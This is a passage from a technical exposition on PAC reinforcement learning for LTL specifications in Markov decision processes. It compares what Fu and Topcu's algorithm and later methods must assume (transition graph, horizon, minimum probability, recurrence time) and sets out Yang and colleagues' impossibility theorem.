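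Adding a shield to Algorithm 1 would also require a new stopping rule. The shield would keep the robot out of the unsafe cells, so unless pooling supplied the missing data, those cells would never become known and the algorithm would never finish. It would have to stop once every state that the robot could reach with the shield in place was known.

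## What must be known before learning starts

A strict shield and the proof of Theorem 1 both require the graph of the MDP. Fu and Topcu write that the agent must have identified the graph once every state is known, so the learned product has exactly the same accepting end components as the true product. Perez and colleagues say instead that the agent needs the graph from the start, as do Asadi and colleagues.

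The known-state test shows that the later authors are right. If an agent has tried an action many times without ever reaching q′, the estimated probability of that transition and its estimated variance are both zero, so the transition passes the test at any tolerance. A state can therefore become known even though one of its possible transitions has never occurred. Replacing the faulty variance test with a fixed number of tries does not help. If a transition has a probability of one in a million, an agent that tries the action 100,000 times still has a 90% chance of missing it.

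Missing a rare transition hardly changes the chance of reaching a given set of states within T steps, but it matters because the agent uses the transition graph to decide where it can stay forever.

### Why the horizon cannot replace the graph

Suppose an agent starts in g and has to stay there forever (□g). It has a safe action, which always keeps it in g, and a leaking action, which keeps it in g except for a one-in-a-million chance of moving it to a state it can never leave. An agent that always takes the safe action satisfies the specification with probability 1, but one that always takes the leaking action eventually leaves g, so it satisfies the specification with probability 0. Perez and colleagues use an example of this kind, adapted from Alur and colleagues, to show that learning such a task depends on the transition probabilities.

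An agent that has not yet seen the leak believes that either action lets it stay in g, so it may settle on the wrong one. Its estimates are off by only 0.000001, which is 5,000 times smaller than the tolerance η of 0.005 for two states, T = 1 and ε = 0.03. Lemma 1 rules out this case only because it requires the learned and true models to have the same graph.

Knowing T does not help the agent decide how long to watch for a leak. The agent starts in C, so the T-step value already equals the eventual value at T = 1, whichever action leaks. By contrast, an agent that knows the graph can tell which action can lead out of g without any observations.

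### Why the graph cannot replace the horizon

Suppose the agent starts in s and has to reach g. It has two actions, and with either one it leaves s with probability p and otherwise stays. When it leaves, the better action takes it to g 90% of the time and into a trap 10% of the time. For the worse action, these figures are reversed. Both actions have the same three possible outcomes, so the agent can't tell from the graph which is better. It has no evidence about which to choose until it first leaves s, which takes 1/p tries on average.

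T supplies the missing lower bound on p. An agent that always takes the better action reaches g within T steps with probability 0.9 × (1 − (1 − p)^T). This probability comes within 0.01 of its limit, 0.9, after about 4.5/p steps, or 4,498 steps for p = 0.001. A user who sets T = 4,498 therefore in effect assumes that departures have a probability of at least about 0.001. The number of observations in Theorem 1 may also grow with T, so the theorem allows enough time to observe departures.

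An agent that has the graph but not T can wait in s until it has seen enough departures. It will finish with probability 1, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take. Without the graph, an agent cannot rule out a leak, however long it watches the leaking action.

### The impossibility theorem

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, showed that every algorithm needs assumptions of some kind. They call an LTL formula PAC-learnable if some algorithm meets the PAC guarantee in every MDP, using a number of samples polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. This list does not include T. They proved that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the formula holds. For example, "p holds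 now and at the next step" is finitary, but "eventually p", "always p" and □◇p are not.

The theorem holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state on request, so it also applies to learners that use random restarts. It holds however much computing time the learner has.

The proof uses two MDPs with states g, h and q. In one of them, action a₁ leads from g to h with probability p, action a₂ leads from g to q with probability p, and both otherwise leave the agent in g. In the other MDP, a₁ and a₂ are swapped. The task is to reach h. As long as every sample has ended in g, the agent has no evidence about which MDP it is in, and in at least one of them its chance of returning a good policy is at most one half. The chance that N samples all end in g is at least (1 − p)^N, so in that MDP the agent fails with probability at least (1 − p)^N/2. Keeping this below δ requires

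N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the agent needs at least 22 samples when p = 0.1, 2,302 when p = 0.001, and 2.3 million when p = 0.000001. The MDP has three states and two actions in every case, so no polynomial in the permitted quantities can bound the number of samples needed for all values of p.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to every other non-finitary formula. They show that each has a run that repeats the same stretch forever, which the agent could leave after any number of repetitions, with the opposite outcome. They label longer versions of the two MDPs with this run, so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h. They also tested existing learning algorithms on the original pair, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p decreased, the algorithms needed more samples to return a near-optimal policy 90% of the time.

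None of this contradicts Theorem 1, because Fu and Topcu's bound grows with T, and T grows as 1/p in these MDPs. Yang and colleagues accordingly class the 2014 algorithm among those that assume extra knowledge about the environment, in this case the time horizon, which they note is generally unknown. They do not mention the graph, whereas Perez and colleagues and Asadi and colleagues mention the graph but not the horizon. The guarantee needs both, but the pair of MDPs in the impossibility proof does not show this because either one would be enough there. A learner could use the graph to tell which action can lead to h, or T to tell how long to wait for a departure.

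### Changing the logic

Fu and Topcu had raised the problem themselves four years earlier in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), written with Michael Littman and others. They argued that LTL specifications are sometimes impossible to learn. Their example is also □g, with two actions that each keep the agent in g with a probability at or near 1. No finite number of trials can distinguish a probability of exactly 1 from one slightly below it, yet the agent's success depends entirely on the difference. They concluded that LTL has no simulation lemma, the kind of result that Lemma 1 had provided in 2014. The two papers are consistent because Lemma 1 rules out differences in the graph, and an action that always stays in g has a different graph from one that almost always does.

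Their alternative, geometric LTL (GLTL), gives every temporal operator a random time limit. In □_μ g, the requirement expires after each step with probability 1 − μ, and the agent succeeds if g has held until then. With μ = 0.9, the agent has to stay in g for ten steps on average. The action that leaves g once in a million tries succeeds with probability 0.99999, so choosing it by mistake barely reduces the chance of success.

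But if the user wants the agent to stay in g for ten million steps on average, μ has to be 0.9999999. The leaking action then succeeds only about 9% of the time, and the agent again has to detect a one-in-a-million leak. The advantage of μ over T is that the user chooses μ but has to know T, which is a property of the environment.

Littman and colleagues also wanted specifications that keep their meaning when the environment changes, which rewards often do not. Suppose an agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state. One path passes through a bad state for a single step. A second path avoids that state but has some chance of leaving the agent stuck in a bad state forever. Take a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal. If the chance of getting stuck is 0.1, a penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state makes the agent choose the second path. If the chance is 0.3, no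 penalty does, because the risk of endless penalties outweighs the single certain one. Under a GLTL formula for "no bad state until the goal", even one visit to a bad state is a failure, so the agent chooses the second path in both cases.

### What other algorithms assume

Another option is to keep LTL but assume instead that every non-zero transition probability is at least some number p_min. An agent can then find out where it can stay forever by trying each action often enough. For example, with p_min = 0.05, an action that can lead out of a set of states has less than a 0.1% chance of keeping the agent inside it 135 times in a row.

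Also in 2014, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues built an algorithm on this assumption in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*. Their agent needs a lower limit on p_min and upper limits on the number of states and the number of actions per state. It keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the success probability for each action and stops when the two are within ε of each other at the initial state. When a run goes on too long, the agent treats the states and actions that keep recurring as an end component and merges them into a single state.

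Brázdil and colleagues' method works for every MDP and extends to LTL, but their definition of PAC does not limit the number of samples. With eight states, two actions, p_min = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, their formula requires an action to be tried more than 10³⁰ times before the first update of its estimates. Their experiments used a different version, which is given the transition probabilities.

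Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) also assume a lower bound on p_min. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2019 algorithm runs for a given time, then returns a policy and a bound on its error. That bound can be as large as 1, in which case it guarantees nothing. Asadi and colleagues add that the algorithm can use the graph instead of p_min, but has no bound on the number of samples.

Perez and colleagues replace both the graph and T with one number, the ε-recurrence time. For a fixed policy, this is the number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has visited every state of an end component twice and will never leave that component. For an MDP, it is the largest value over all policies that always choose the same action in the same state, which is why their agent doesn't need the graph. The drawback is that a slow policy raises the recurrence time even if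 the optimal policy settles at once. In the leak example, Fu and Topcu's T is 1, but the recurrence time with ε = 0.05 is about 3 million because the leaking policy takes that long to settle.

Their algorithm uses a full Hoeffding count, with the recurrence time in place of T. The policy it returns is within 6ε of the optimum. Errors in the probabilities contribute ε, and runs that have not settled in time contribute 2ε. The sum, 3ε, is doubled for the same reason as in Lemma 2.

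In Fu and Topcu's gridworld example, an agent has to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product MDP has 12 states and four actions, and the recurrence time is 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the required number of tries is about 71 million for each action in each state, and the program took about 40 minutes. Even then, the algorithm guaranteed only a policy within 0.3 of the optimum.

Svoboda and colleagues (2024) use a parameter called the expected conditional distance. As Asadi and colleagues explain, this is the average number of steps an optimal policy takes to reach its target, counting only the runs that reach it. In the example with the ditch, an agent on the careful route leaves the start with probability 0.4 at each step, so the distance is 2.5. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of successful runs take more than 250 steps, so a horizon of 250 is long enough, although nine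 steps would also be enough.

The expected conditional distance is useful when the agent can recognise its target. With an LTL task, the agent first has to work out which states belong to C. In the leak example, the agent starts in C, so the distance is 0 and gives no information about the leak.

Fu and Topcu named as a next step two-player games in which an opponent tries to make the agent fail. According to Asadi and colleagues, Wen and Topcu later found a PAC algorithm for games with LTL objectives, but it requires both players to use the same algorithm and share the same information. Asadi and colleagues remove both conditions for the simpler task of reaching a target. The players still have to cooperate while they learn, because an opponent could otherwise prevent learning by repeating an irrelevant move. If the expected conditional distance is at most L, the number of samples grows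 as L⁷/ε¹⁰, so halving the error ε requires about 1,000 times as many samples.

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) proposed a different method in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, published the same year as Fu and Topcu's work. For each pair (J, K) of the Rabin automaton, they give the agent a positive reward in K and a penalty in J, then apply ordinary discounted learning. If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, this finds one, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. They prove that suitable values exist, but an agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot tell whether its values are suitable. The theorem also does not cover tasks like the one with the ditch, where the highest possible probability of satisfying the specification is 0.875.

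| Work | What the user must supply or ensure | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Topcu | The graph and the optimal policy's horizon T | LTL: within ε of the optimum, with polynomially many observations |
| Brázdil and colleagues | A lower limit on non-zero transition probabilities | LTL: within ε, with no polynomial bound |
| Ashok and colleagues | The same limit, or the graph | Reachability: an error bound at any time, which may be 1 |
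| Perez and colleagues | The recurrence time over all policies | LTL: within 6ε, with polynomially many observations |
| Svoboda and colleagues | The expected conditional distance | Reachability: a PAC guarantee |
| Sadigh and colleagues | A high enough discount factor and a large enough penalty | LTL: success with probability 1 where possible, with no bound on observations |
| Wen and Topcu | Players that share their algorithm and information | LTL in games: a PAC guarantee |
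| Asadi and colleagues | The expected conditional distance for games | Reachability in games: within ε, with polynomially many observations |

### Guessing the missing number

Users rarely know any of these parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* therefore presents an algorithm that guesses p_min and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every non-zero probability is at least 1/2^k, and it also aims for an error and a failure probability of 1/2^k. If the smallest probability is really 0.001, the assumption is correct and the PAC guarantee holds at every stage from stage 10 onwards.

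The algorithm considers only finitely many policies, so there is a fixed gap between the best value and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, any near-optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

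The agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage. In tests on nine benchmark models, the policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16. As in Fu and Topcu's longest run, the agent had a good policy long before it could certify that the policy was good.

Fu and Topcu suggested something similar for T, starting at T = 1 and raising it by one at a time. They also said they were working on a version of the algorithm that does not need T. In the example with slow departures and p = 0.001, an agent that raises T this way would have a long enough horizon from T = 4,498 onwards, but it would not know this. Raising T does not help in the leak example, because T = 1 is already correct and the agent lacks the graph. A correct guess at p_min helps in both examples,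 since it limits how rare a leak can be and how long a departure can take.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, consider optimality in the limit close to the best possible guarantee, because the known PAC guarantees depend on quantities that an agent cannot observe. Their algorithm achieves it without guessing any such quantity. It is a form of undiscounted Q-learning, which stores one value for each action in each state and updates it each time the agent tries that action. The convergence proof applies only if the agent cannot stay forever anywhere except in targets and dead ends. Merging each end component into a single state brings any MDP into this form, but Brázdil and colleagues point out that the standard algorithms for doing this before learning require the MDP's transition graph.
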